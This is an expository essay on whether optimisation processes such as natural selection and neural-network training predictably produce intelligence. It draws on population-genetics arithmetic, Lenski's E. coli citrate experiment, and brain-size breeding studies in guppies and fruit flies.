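# Does the usefulness of intelligence make it a predictable outcome of optimisation?

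## What does it mean to call intelligence a predictable outcome?

Intelligence is useful for a wide range of tasks, from finding food to designing bridges. Some scientists have concluded from this that any powerful process that rewards success will eventually produce intelligent things. The two most relevant processes are natural selection, which shaped living organisms, and the training of neural networks, which produces most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how these processes work and on what "useful" means in each.

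### Two optimisation processes

Natural selection and neural-network training are both optimisation processes, meaning they repeatedly change something and keep the changes that score better by some measure.

In natural selection the measure is fitness, the expected reproductive success of an organism or of a gene variant. Organisms pass copies of their genes to their offspring, and occasional copying errors make the offspring differ. Some of these differences affect fitness. Variants with higher fitness leave more copies on average, so they make up a larger share of the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Over many thousands of generations small differences can add up to an eye or a wing. Selection depends only on a variant's current effects, so a variant that reduces its bearer's number of offspring now will tend to disappear, even if it would be beneficial in a million years.

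A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The usual way to train one is gradient descent. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula measures how wrong the output is. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the amount by which the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Each parameter moves a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the next example comes in. In symbols, one step is

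θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ is the list of all parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Gradient descent has an advantage over natural selection, which has to wait for a good variant to turn up by chance: it calculates a good direction for all the parameters at once. But it is just as short-sighted, because the slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the network as it stands.

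### General intelligence

Intelligence here means general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at only one kind. Researchers have tried to define it precisely in several ways.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence had in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result; it can be an animal or a computer program. In their mathematical version the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, with a cap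 of 1 on the total. Its overall intelligence is a weighted sum of these scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's score in that environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. K can only be approximated, so the formula works better as a definition than as a test.

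An agent with only a narrow skill scores very low under this formula. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays chess very well but can do nothing else. Chess is a complicated environment, so the formula gives it little weight. A crude program that tracks which actions have brought the most reward, and picks the best-looking one nine times in ten, ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

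A rival definition is based on learning instead of performance. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. He includes these qualifications because a developer can achieve high performance at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Generality is then a matter of degree, and always relative to some range of tasks. For example, people are close to optimal at finding the shortest tour of a small number of points on a map, which resembles navigation, but they do worse than a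 very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest tour.

Both definitions have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that no system with finite resources could do well across all of Legg and Hutter's environments, and that Chollet contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles used to measure skill acquisition, may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

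How safely we can say that intelligence is useful depends on how we define it. Legg and Hutter define a highly intelligent agent as one that collects a lot of reward across a weighted sum of all environments, so intelligence is useful almost by definition. But an animal lives in only one environment, where a forager as specialised as Deep Blue might beat a generalist. On Chollet's definition, intelligence is much more useful where new tasks keep turning up than where they don't.

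### The inference

The argument is that intelligence helps with most tasks and an optimisation process keeps what helps, so a process that is strong enough and runs for long enough will produce intelligence.

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued for a version of this idea while defending the search for signals from other civilisations. In *The SETI Debate*, he conceded that evolution does not plan, but held that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". To illustrate, he supposed that the chance of technical intelligence reaches about 50 per cent when a planetary system is about 5 billion years old, and then keeps rising. The biologist Ernst Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes the principle, because bacteria, fungi and plants would have become smart if being smart were simply better, and they never did.

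In his half of *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr could think of only two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence: natural selection does not favour it at all, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Either would weaken the inference that intelligence is predictable because it is useful. If selection does not favour high intelligence, it is not useful in the sense that matters for evolution, whereas if it is hard to acquire, it may be very useful and still fail to evolve.

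### Useful to whom?

"Helps" is ambiguous, because an ability can be useful to the agent that has it, raise the score that the optimisation process uses, or be useful to a person who set up the process. These often happen together, but they don't have to.

Natural selection preserves abilities only for their effect on fitness, which can differ from their usefulness to the individual. If a couple use contraception, have one child and spend the time they gain on work they love, their intelligence has served their own goals very well but has probably lowered their fitness. Organisms can also have high fitness without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that if the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

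The same gap exists in training. Suppose that a network being trained to label photographs of birds also acquired, by accident, a slight ability to plan journeys. Its designers might welcome this, but if the ability made no difference to the labels, the slope of the error would be zero for any parameter that affected only journey planning, and gradient descent would do nothing to improve it. Conversely, a network can lower its training error by memorising answers even when its designers wanted it to reason. The designers' wishes affect the network only through the error measure and the examples they choose, although they can change both.

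*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) distinguishes between instrumental value, which is usefulness as a means to something else, intrinsic value, which is worth in itself, and survival value, which is a contribution to the persistence of a species. Intrinsic value does not matter to the inference from usefulness to predictability, because it can affect an optimisation process only through the score. Survival value is harder to assess, because what is good for an individual can be bad for its species. Klotz cites one study in which birds with relatively large brains had lower mortality, and another in which larger-brained mammals faced a greater risk of extinction, because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

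Klotz gives most weight to persistence, and on that measure intelligence looks unimpressive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, compared with about 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*. That is a fair point about whether intelligence is good for a species in the long run, but it has less bearing on whether evolution will produce it. Selection works mainly within populations, one generation at a time, so a trait can spread even if it shortens the life of the species.

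### Possible, favoured, expected

Claims about what a process will produce differ in strength. Intelligence is a possible outcome if the process has at least one way of producing it, as human beings show natural selection does. It is favoured if, among the variants that actually arise, the more intelligent ones tend to score better. It is predictable if someone who knew the process and its conditions, but not its history, should expect it with high probability. The history is left out so that the prediction doesn't rely on hindsight.

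A process can favour an outcome without making it likely. Suppose a weighted die lands on six one time in four. The die favours six, but any single throw will probably land on another number. Over twenty throws, however, the chance of at least one six is above 99 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs to know the number of tries as well as how strongly the process favours a result. The starting point also matters. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, imagine giving a newborn child the task of learning to get to the airport. The skill is possible and would be useful, but there are far too many things to try in a reasonable time. The odds improve if the child first learns to crawl and then to walk.

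Sagan's principle, which is qualified by "other things being equal", supports the claim that evolution favours intelligence, but it is far from enough to support his figure of 50 per cent.

### Wheels and red blood

Wheels show that a thing can be useful without being a likely result of optimisation. Human transport depends on them, but no known animal moves on them, though a few species curl up and roll. Bacteria come closest, with corkscrew-shaped tails turned by a tiny rotary motor at the base. A large animal would struggle to evolve wheels because blood vessels cannot cross from an axle to feed living tissue in a freely spinning wheel, and because a half-evolved wheel would probably be worse than none. Biologists call such a stretch of inferior intermediates a fitness valley.

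The example is imperfect because wheels are most useful to people, on roads they have built. Rolling resistance on sand is ten to fifteen times what it is on concrete, and a wheel may be unable to climb an obstacle taller than about 40 per cent of its own height. When the roads of the Roman Empire fell into disrepair, people in the Middle East and North Africa gave up wheeled transport for camels. Animals may lack wheels partly because wheels would do them little good.

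The opposite case is a by-product, which is likely but not useful. Human blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in it. Once selection had favoured haemoglobin, red blood was almost certain, although the colour does not help carry oxygen. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised fellow biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each, out of "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent".

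Some of human generality may be a by-product. Chollet points out that people can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, though neither task guided human evolution. His explanation is that evolution optimised the mind for adaptability in a narrower set of circumstances. If he is right, a forecaster who knew only which tasks mattered to early humans would have underestimated the range of tasks their descendants could do.

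### What the inference leaves out

For usefulness to make intelligence a predictable outcome, five further conditions have to hold.

1. A path of small improvements must lead from the present system to an intelligent one.
2. The benefits of intelligence, by the process's own measure, must exceed its costs, such as the energy that a large brain consumes.
3. There must be no cheaper substitute, such as a fixed instinct or a store of memorised answers, that does the job about as well.
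4. The process must have enough variation to work on and enough time to find the improvements.
5. The surroundings must reward generality, by posing problems that are varied or unfamiliar enough for narrow skills to fall short.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that environments usually reward generality. They describe specialisation as the predictable consequence of limited resources and of environments that reward only a few tasks, so they start from the same kind of process as Sagan but predict nearly the opposite result. They base part of their argument on the No Free Lunch theorem, a 1997 result which implies that no learning or search method is best for every problem. The theorem is not enough to support their argument alone, because it covers all possible problems, including endless ones with no pattern to learn, whereas real environments contain a great deal of shared structure. Chollet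 draws a more modest lesson from the same theorem, which is that a system has to make assumptions about data to learn from it.

Wheels seem difficult for animals to evolve, burdensome to have and poorly suited to their surroundings, so it is hard to attribute their absence to any one of these. Mayr's argument has the same problem, because a lineage that never became intelligent may have had no use for intelligence, or may have had plenty of use for it but no way to evolve it.

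## Why do useful traits sometimes fail to evolve?

For traits simpler than intelligence, biologists can often tell whether a species lacks a trait because the trait wouldn't be useful or because the species has no workable way to evolve it. They can calculate the expected wait for a beneficial change using mathematical models of populations, and they can watch evolution happen in bacteria, which evolve quickly.

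### From an advantage to a trait

Selection can spread a useful trait through a population only if a heritable variant with that trait arises. A crow that works out how to open a latch may eat better than its neighbours, but if its genes had nothing to do with the discovery, its chicks will not inherit the ability. A heritable variant must also survive its first few generations, when very few individuals carry it, before it can spread.

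Most beneficial mutations disappear within a few generations of arising. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die in a storm or fail to find a mate however good its genes are. According to *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, a mutation that gives a small advantage in a large population of steady size has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first generation.

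The overall chance of survival follows from a short argument that goes back to the 1920s. Suppose that an individual without the mutation leaves one surviving offspring on average, and a carrier leaves 1 + s. The number s is the selective advantage, so s = 0.05 means 5 per cent more offspring. Let q be the probability that the descendants of a single carrier never die out. The carrier's line fails only if the line of every one of its offspring fails. If the number of offspring varies around its average in the simplest random way (a Poisson distribution), then

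1 − q = e^(−(1 + s)q)

and for small s the solution is very close to q = 2s. Biologists call this Haldane's formula. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring, which is about 1 in the standard model. Simulations bear the rule out. In *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, the researchers put a single beneficial variant into a virtual population of 250,000 and followed it until it had either taken over or died out, 200,000 times for each value of s. The share of successes stayed close to 2s for small advantages and fell below it for large ones.

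A mutation that raises the number of offspring by 5 per cent has a large advantage by natural standards, but only about one chance in ten of lasting. If it does last, it spreads through a population of 100,000 within a few hundred generations.

### Paths with a dip

How long a population waits for a useful trait can depend far more on the path to the trait than on how useful it is. Take a population of N = 100,000 haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Any particular mutation occurs with probability u = 10⁻⁸ per birth, and the trait gives an advantage of s = 0.05. If one mutation is enough to produce the trait, that mutation arises N·u times per generation and escapes early loss with probability 2s. Lasting copies therefore appear at a rate of

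N · u · 2s = 10⁵ × 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per generation,

which means an average wait of 10,000 generations.

Now suppose that the same trait needs two mutations, and that an organism with only one of them leaves 1 per cent fewer offspring than normal (d = 0.01). This is a fitness valley with a single step at the bottom. The harmful mutation still arises N·u times per generation, but each time it founds a line that dwindles by 1 per cent per generation and produces, on average, about 1/d = 100 individuals before it dies out. Each of those individuals has a chance u of acquiring the missing mutation, and the resulting double mutant lasts with probability 2s. The rate is now

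N · u · u · 2s/d = 10⁻¹⁰ per generation,

and the average wait is 10 billion generations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is more than twice the age of the Earth.

Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give both rates and the conditions under which they hold. The cost d has to be much larger than 2√(us), which is about 0.000045 here. The population has to be larger than about 600, so that the harmful intermediate almost never takes over by luck. And N·u has to be below 1, so that mutants turn up one at a time. The example meets all of these. Their formulas also cover the case of an intermediate that does no harm:

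| Path to the same 5 per cent advantage | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|
| One mutation | 10,000 |
| Two mutations, harmless intermediate | about 22 million |
| Two mutations, intermediate costs 1 per cent | 10 billion |

Doubling the trait's advantage would only halve the wait, whether the population takes the one-step path or the one through a harmful intermediate, whereas the harmful intermediate multiplies the wait by a million. A second, equally harmful intermediate would multiply it by roughly a million again. If both paths were open and taking one closed off the other, the population would take the one-step path about 999,999 times in a million.

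Some populations cross valleys more easily than this. Ochs and Desai found that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the nearest improvement rather than cross a valley. In very small populations, a harmful mutation can spread to everyone by chance. Very large ones contain so many harmful mutants that one of them soon acquires the mutation it lacks. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) showed that splitting a population into small groups with occasional migration can also speed up the crossing, under fairly narrow conditions. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* lists natural examples of valley crossing in cancers, microbes and the viruses behind pandemic waves, all of which involve enormous numbers of cells or particles. Large animals have much smaller populations and much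 longer generations. But nobody has mapped the mutations that led to human intelligence, so we don't know how many valleys, if any, were on the way.

### How long can a search take?

The arithmetic above assumes a path of known length. Theorists have also studied how the time to find a useful genetic sequence grows with the sequence's length, L. They distinguish polynomial growth, in which the time rises as a fixed power of L, from exponential growth, in which each additional letter multiplies the time by a constant factor. For a sequence of 100 letters, L³ is a million, while 2^L is about 10³⁰.

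In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues proved that the time a population needs to find a target sequence grows exponentially with the sequence's length in many cases where one might expect selection to help. In their model, sequences are written in the four letters of DNA, and mutation changes one letter at a time. Fitness rises towards the target only within a certain distance of it, and beyond that distance the population drifts. A random sequence differs from the target in about three-quarters of its letters. If fitness starts to rise only closer to the target than that, the population can reach the slope only by chance. Drift keeps carrying it away, because more mutations spoil a correct letter than fix a wrong one. Scattering many targets evenly across the space of sequences does not necessarily make the search time polynomial.

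The same paper describes a way around this problem. Suppose some process, such as accidental gene duplication, keeps supplying new copies of a sequence that is only k mutations away from the target. Most copies will mutate away from the target without ever reaching it. But the chance that a copy's next k mutations are all the right ones is roughly one in L^k, so if the supply continues, the expected time to reach the target is polynomial in L.

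Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, challenged another assumption, that a population can quickly reach at least a local peak, a variant that no single mutation can improve. He showed that some landscapes have only one peak and a short uphill route to it from every starting point, but a population that takes uphill steps as they come can still follow an exponentially long route. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak in polynomial time. This last result depends on an unproven conjecture in computer science that most specialists believe.

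Both papers concern worst cases. The flat plain is an obstacle mainly if evolution starts from something like a random sequence, and evolution usually starts from a working gene. Kaznatcheev left open how common hard landscapes are in nature. Even on a hard landscape, a population keeps improving as it climbs, and it may gain many useful traits without ever reaching the top. Still, the theorems tighten one of the conditions for predicting intelligence from its usefulness. An uphill path has to exist, and the population also has to be likely to follow it in the time available.

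### Thirty thousand generations beside a free meal

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, which ran out after six or seven generations. Every 500 generations the researchers froze a sample, which they could later revive.

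The liquid also contained citrate, about twelve molecules of it for every molecule of glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces this to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had added far more citrate than necessary, for unrelated reasons. *E. coli* can digest citrate once it is inside the cell, and it has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate in. But it normally switches that gene on only when there is no oxygen, and Lenski's flasks had plenty. So every population was surrounded by a large supply of potential food from the first day, and already had nearly all the machinery for using it.

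For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population contained a few cells that could grow weakly on it. Shortly after generation 33,000, their descendants, which grew better on citrate, became the majority, and the population grew several-fold. When the flask turned cloudy in January 2003, the laboratory suspected contamination and restarted the culture from a frozen sample, but the new culture turned cloudy too within three weeks.

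Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations for the result. The ability might have needed a single, extraordinarily rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or it might have needed an ordinary mutation that could work only after earlier ones had occurred. To test this, Blount revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the trait had depended on one rare mutation, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to acquire it. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that 13 of the 270 clones tested across all the replays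 produced citrate users, and that all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

The 2012 study also identified the mutation that produced the ability. The mutation copied a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters next to the original, which put one copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. The resulting ability was weak. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a closely related clone, it gave an advantage of only about 1 per cent. Further copies of the rearranged segment then strengthened the ability.

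Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found out why the bacteria had taken so long to evolve citrate use. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into bacteria from many later generations, and measured how it affected their fitness in competition. It helped the ancestor and other early bacteria slightly, by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. But many other mutations then available improved growth on glucose by much more, so a line of weak citrate users would almost certainly have lost to its rivals before it could improve. Between about generations 10,000 and 20,000, the insertion reduced fitness by about 5 per cent in the line that later gave rise to the citrate users. By about generation 29,000 it was beneficial again, by 2.4 per cent, which was enough because the population had already used up most of the larger improvements.

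Some of the mutations that made the bacteria better at living on glucose had thus put them in a fitness valley, where the first step towards using citrate was harmful. Later mutations happened to reverse this effect. The mutations involved probably affect how the cell handles acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose that bacteria can reabsorb and use. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* likewise attributes the change to an early adaptation in which some cells fed on acetate that others had released. Leon and colleagues reported that after more than 60,000 generations, the other eleven populations still had not evolved the ability to use citrate.

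Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) concluded in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* that the ability's rarity in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of the experimental conditions. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its only food, or with citrate and just enough of another food for about six generations of growth, and obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations and the refinements within 100, and both were of the same kinds as in Lenski's population.

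Leon and colleagues replied that during starvation, cells that can't use citrate cannot grow at all, so even a weak ability to use it is a huge advantage, whatever its side effects. Mutations that improve growth on glucose also no longer compete with it. In one of the 46 cases, a small change in conditions was enough. Van Hofwegen's team grew Lenski's original strain on the same low concentrations of glucose and citrate, but moved it to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day, and it was using citrate after 63 days.

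The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what counts as rare. The total amount of citrate was the same under both schedules, so its general usefulness cannot explain the difference. The schedules differed in how much a small, inefficient first step towards using citrate helped a cell leave more descendants, compared with everything else the cell could do to that end. Anyone predicting the outcome from the amount of unused food would have expected citrate users in all twelve flasks within months.

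### When something else already does the job

An existing solution can also stop a useful ability from evolving, even if no fitness valley lies in the way. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of the reed warbler, a small bird. The warbler can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even when the differences are extremely subtle, but it will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young, even though the chick seems easier to recognise.

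In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, Dornhaus explains that warblers probably never evolved the ability to recognise cuckoo chicks because they recognise cuckoo eggs so well that they seldom meet a chick. As an invented example, suppose that cuckoos lay in 10 nests out of 100. Recognising a cuckoo chick would save the parents one unit of effort in each of those nests, but occasional mistakes with their own chicks would lose them two units per 100 nests. With no other defence, the ability would bring a net gain of eight units. If the warblers already throw out nine cuckoo eggs in ten, only one nest in 100 will contain a cuckoo chick, and the same ability will bring a net loss of one unit. Even if the ability had no drawbacks, its benefit would be a tenth as large, so a mutation for it would be less likely to last.

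Similarly, intelligence benefits an animal only as far as it improves on the instincts and rules of thumb the animal already has. The improvement may be very small, even for an animal that faces many problems intelligence could solve.

### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould generalised from such cases to the whole history of life. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the distant past and letting it run again. Each event in evolution depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so a small early change can redirect everything after it. Biologists call this dependence contingency. Gould concluded that a replay would produce a living world very different from ours, and he saw no reason to expect it to contain anything like human intelligence.

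His best-known opponent is another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, who holds that selection leaves organisms with few good options, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, Conway Morris (2010) notes that even the rotary motor that drives the tails of bacteria evolved separately in the archaea, a different group of single-celled organisms. Several animal lineages have also independently evolved impressive problem-solving abilities.

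Lenski's experiment replayed evolution on a small scale in twelve parallel populations, and the results were mostly the same. All twelve populations became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly. They all grew faster on glucose, evolved larger cells, and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose, through similar deletions of DNA. At least three genes changed in every population, although most genes changed in none. Van Hofwegen and colleagues take this as a refutation of Gould. But a single mutation, or a series of mutations that each helped, could produce most of the improvements that all the populations shared. The ability to use citrate needed particular mutations in a particular order, and it appeared only once. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of fitness valleys.

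Repetition also does not by itself show that history is unimportant. Blount points out that lineages may evolve alike because they inherited the same starting point. His example is the three-spined stickleback, a sea fish that colonised lakes in western Canada within the last 12,000 years. In many lakes the fish independently lost much of their bony armour as the same ancestral gene variant spread. In a few lakes they also split into two forms that do not interbreed, one feeding near the bottom and the other in open water. These repeated splits suggest that something about lake life favours them. But the sea flooded the lakes with two forms a second time, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first, and brought in a second wave of colonists. These lakes do not otherwise differ in any obvious way from lakes with one form.

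Dornhaus concludes from contingency that biologists can explain in hindsight why a lineage took up a way of life that calls for intelligence, but cannot predict it. This goes too far for evolution in general, since anyone who had watched six of Lenski's populations could have predicted a good deal about the other six. It is more plausible for traits that depend on many earlier changes. The sticklebacks are an intermediate case. Someone who knew the ecology of every lake, but not its history, could have said that a split was possible and perhaps that selection would favour it. To predict where it would happen, they would also have needed to know which lakes the sea had flooded twice.

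## What does intelligence cost, and when does it pay?

A species may be able to evolve greater intelligence easily and still not do so, because a brain uses resources that an animal could otherwise use to produce young. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. During a famine an animal can grow more slowly or put off breeding, but it cannot reduce its brain's energy use in the same way. An interruption in the brain's energy supply generally does lasting damage (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023, *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*).

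Intelligence has other drawbacks besides the energy it uses. Larger-brained species tend to mature later and breed more slowly. Dornhaus points out that gathering information takes time away from gathering food. Until an animal has learned, it also makes mistakes that the right instinct would prevent.

Some animals keep energy-intensive brain tissue only while they need it. *Evolutionary ecology of intraspecific brain size variation* (Gonda, Herczeg and Merilä, 2013) cites evidence that the brain regions songbirds use for singing change size with the seasons.

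### How animals afford large brains

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a larger brain can evolve only if other organs that use a lot of energy shrink to match. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to a comparison with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the two species use similar amounts of energy per kilogram of body mass at rest. Humans have a much smaller gut, which also uses a lot of energy. A richer diet, such as one with more meat, would have let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut.

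Shrinking the gut now looks like only one of several ways to meet a brain's energy needs. Van Schaik and colleagues favour the broader expensive-brain hypothesis, in which a species can either take in more energy or use less of it for digestion, growth or reproduction. They report that a recent review found extensive support for this hypothesis. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said that recent work pointed to "a variety of trade-offs" across species.

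Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, doubts that energy demands alone could have kept other species from evolving human-like intelligence. Animals can get more energy by switching to richer food, foraging in groups or using simple tools, and a cleverer animal should be better at all of these. Powered flight required equally profound changes to the body, yet it evolved several times. Arold suspects that another limit is the harm individuals and groups suffer from the emotional and social complexity that such intelligence requires. This harm would be much harder to measure than energy use.

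According to the cognitive-buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal survive changes and dangers that its instincts don't prepare it for. The comparative evidence is fairly good. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians in which larger-brained species were more likely to survive when people introduced them to new areas. Larger-brained species also live longer among birds, frogs and most mammals, though not among reptiles. But these are correlations, and while a large brain may lengthen life, a long-lived species may instead have more time for the benefits of a large brain to outweigh its drawbacks.

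### Guppies with larger brains

Breeding experiments can help separate cause from correlation. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) discuss their experiment breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. They began with three separate stocks of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed before weighing the parents' brains. In each stock, they continued one line from the offspring of the largest-brained fifth of the pairs and another from the offspring of the smallest-brained fifth. After only two generations, the lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size.

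The researchers then trained females to find food beside a card showing either two or four symbols. When they later put out the cards without food, the large-brained females chose the correct side more often. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested, for example, that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to link the symbols with food, or that the large-brained fish might have had an inborn preference for one of the numbers. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten daily, because the training food was its only food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such difference in preference.

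Large-brained males had shown no advantage in the number test, perhaps because the reward was food. A female guppy's reproductive success depends mainly on food, while a male's depends mainly on access to females. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, therefore put 36 males through a maze with a female at the end, once a day for two weeks. Over the last three days, the large-brained males took 47 seconds on average to reach her, against 86 seconds for the small-brained males. The two groups did not differ in how readily they set off, and earlier tests had found no difference in swimming speed. The evidence that the large-brained males learned faster is weaker, because the difference in learning rate fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers left out the first day.

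The advantage also did not extend to every kind of learning. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a test on 96 females from the seventh generation in which the rewarded choice was repeatedly reversed, so the fish had to unlearn what they had just learned. Brain size did not predict the learning strategies they used, although by the fifth generation the lines already differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

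The drawbacks appeared as quickly as the benefits. After two generations, large-brained females had guts 8 per cent smaller and large-brained males had guts 20 per cent smaller, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, and large-brained fish produced fewer offspring. In the 2015 study, Kotrschal and colleagues looked for signs that the fish made up for their smaller guts, but found no clear difference in appetite or in the share of energy the fish extracted from food. Large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They caught up by adulthood, but small young guppies are more vulnerable in the wild, and size affects when they mature.

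Two generations of selective breeding were enough to change guppies' brain size, so a shortage of heritable variation cannot explain why wild guppies don't have larger brains. A fitness valley doesn't seem to block the first steps either, because the larger-brained fish were better at finding mates. More probably, the benefits of a slightly larger brain roughly balance its disadvantages in the rivers of Trinidad, where the ancestors of these fish lived. Researchers shifted this balance in the laboratory by choosing the parents and supplying food six days a week. A change of 10 or 15 per cent in a fish brain is far from human intelligence, and Aiello wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice before drawing conclusions beyond guppies.

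### Flies that learn better

Other biologists have bred animals for learning itself, without selecting on the brain. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, gave flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay their eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same two flavours without quinine, and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the flies had become markedly better at avoiding it.

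Selection for one learning task can improve performance on others. In at least one set of fly populations, the improvement carried over to a task that involved a different behaviour, different stimuli and a different kind of punishment. This gives some support to the idea that rewarding one narrow skill can produce a broader ability, although the breadth here is very modest.

Flies that learned better had larvae that competed less well with other larvae, and their adult lives were shorter. Conversely, long-lived flies were almost 40 per cent worse at learning early in life, according to *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008). *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies that adapted over generations to poor food also evolved a reduced ability to learn.

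However, *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) reports only modest trade-offs in a parasitoid wasp that learned quickly.

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* offers three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well: selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the necessary genetic variation, or the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits. The flies' rapid response to selection counts against a lack of variation, at least in that species. To decide between the other two explanations, we need to know when learning is more useful than a fixed instinct.

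### When learning beats instinct

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens argued that the value of learning depends on how the pattern of change in the environment compares with the length of a life. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within one. An animal can inherit the best action if it never changes, so it doesn't need to learn it, but if the best action changes too fast, what the animal learns is out of date before it can be used. Dornhaus cites *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) for this second limit, which also applies when the available cues are too unreliable to learn from.

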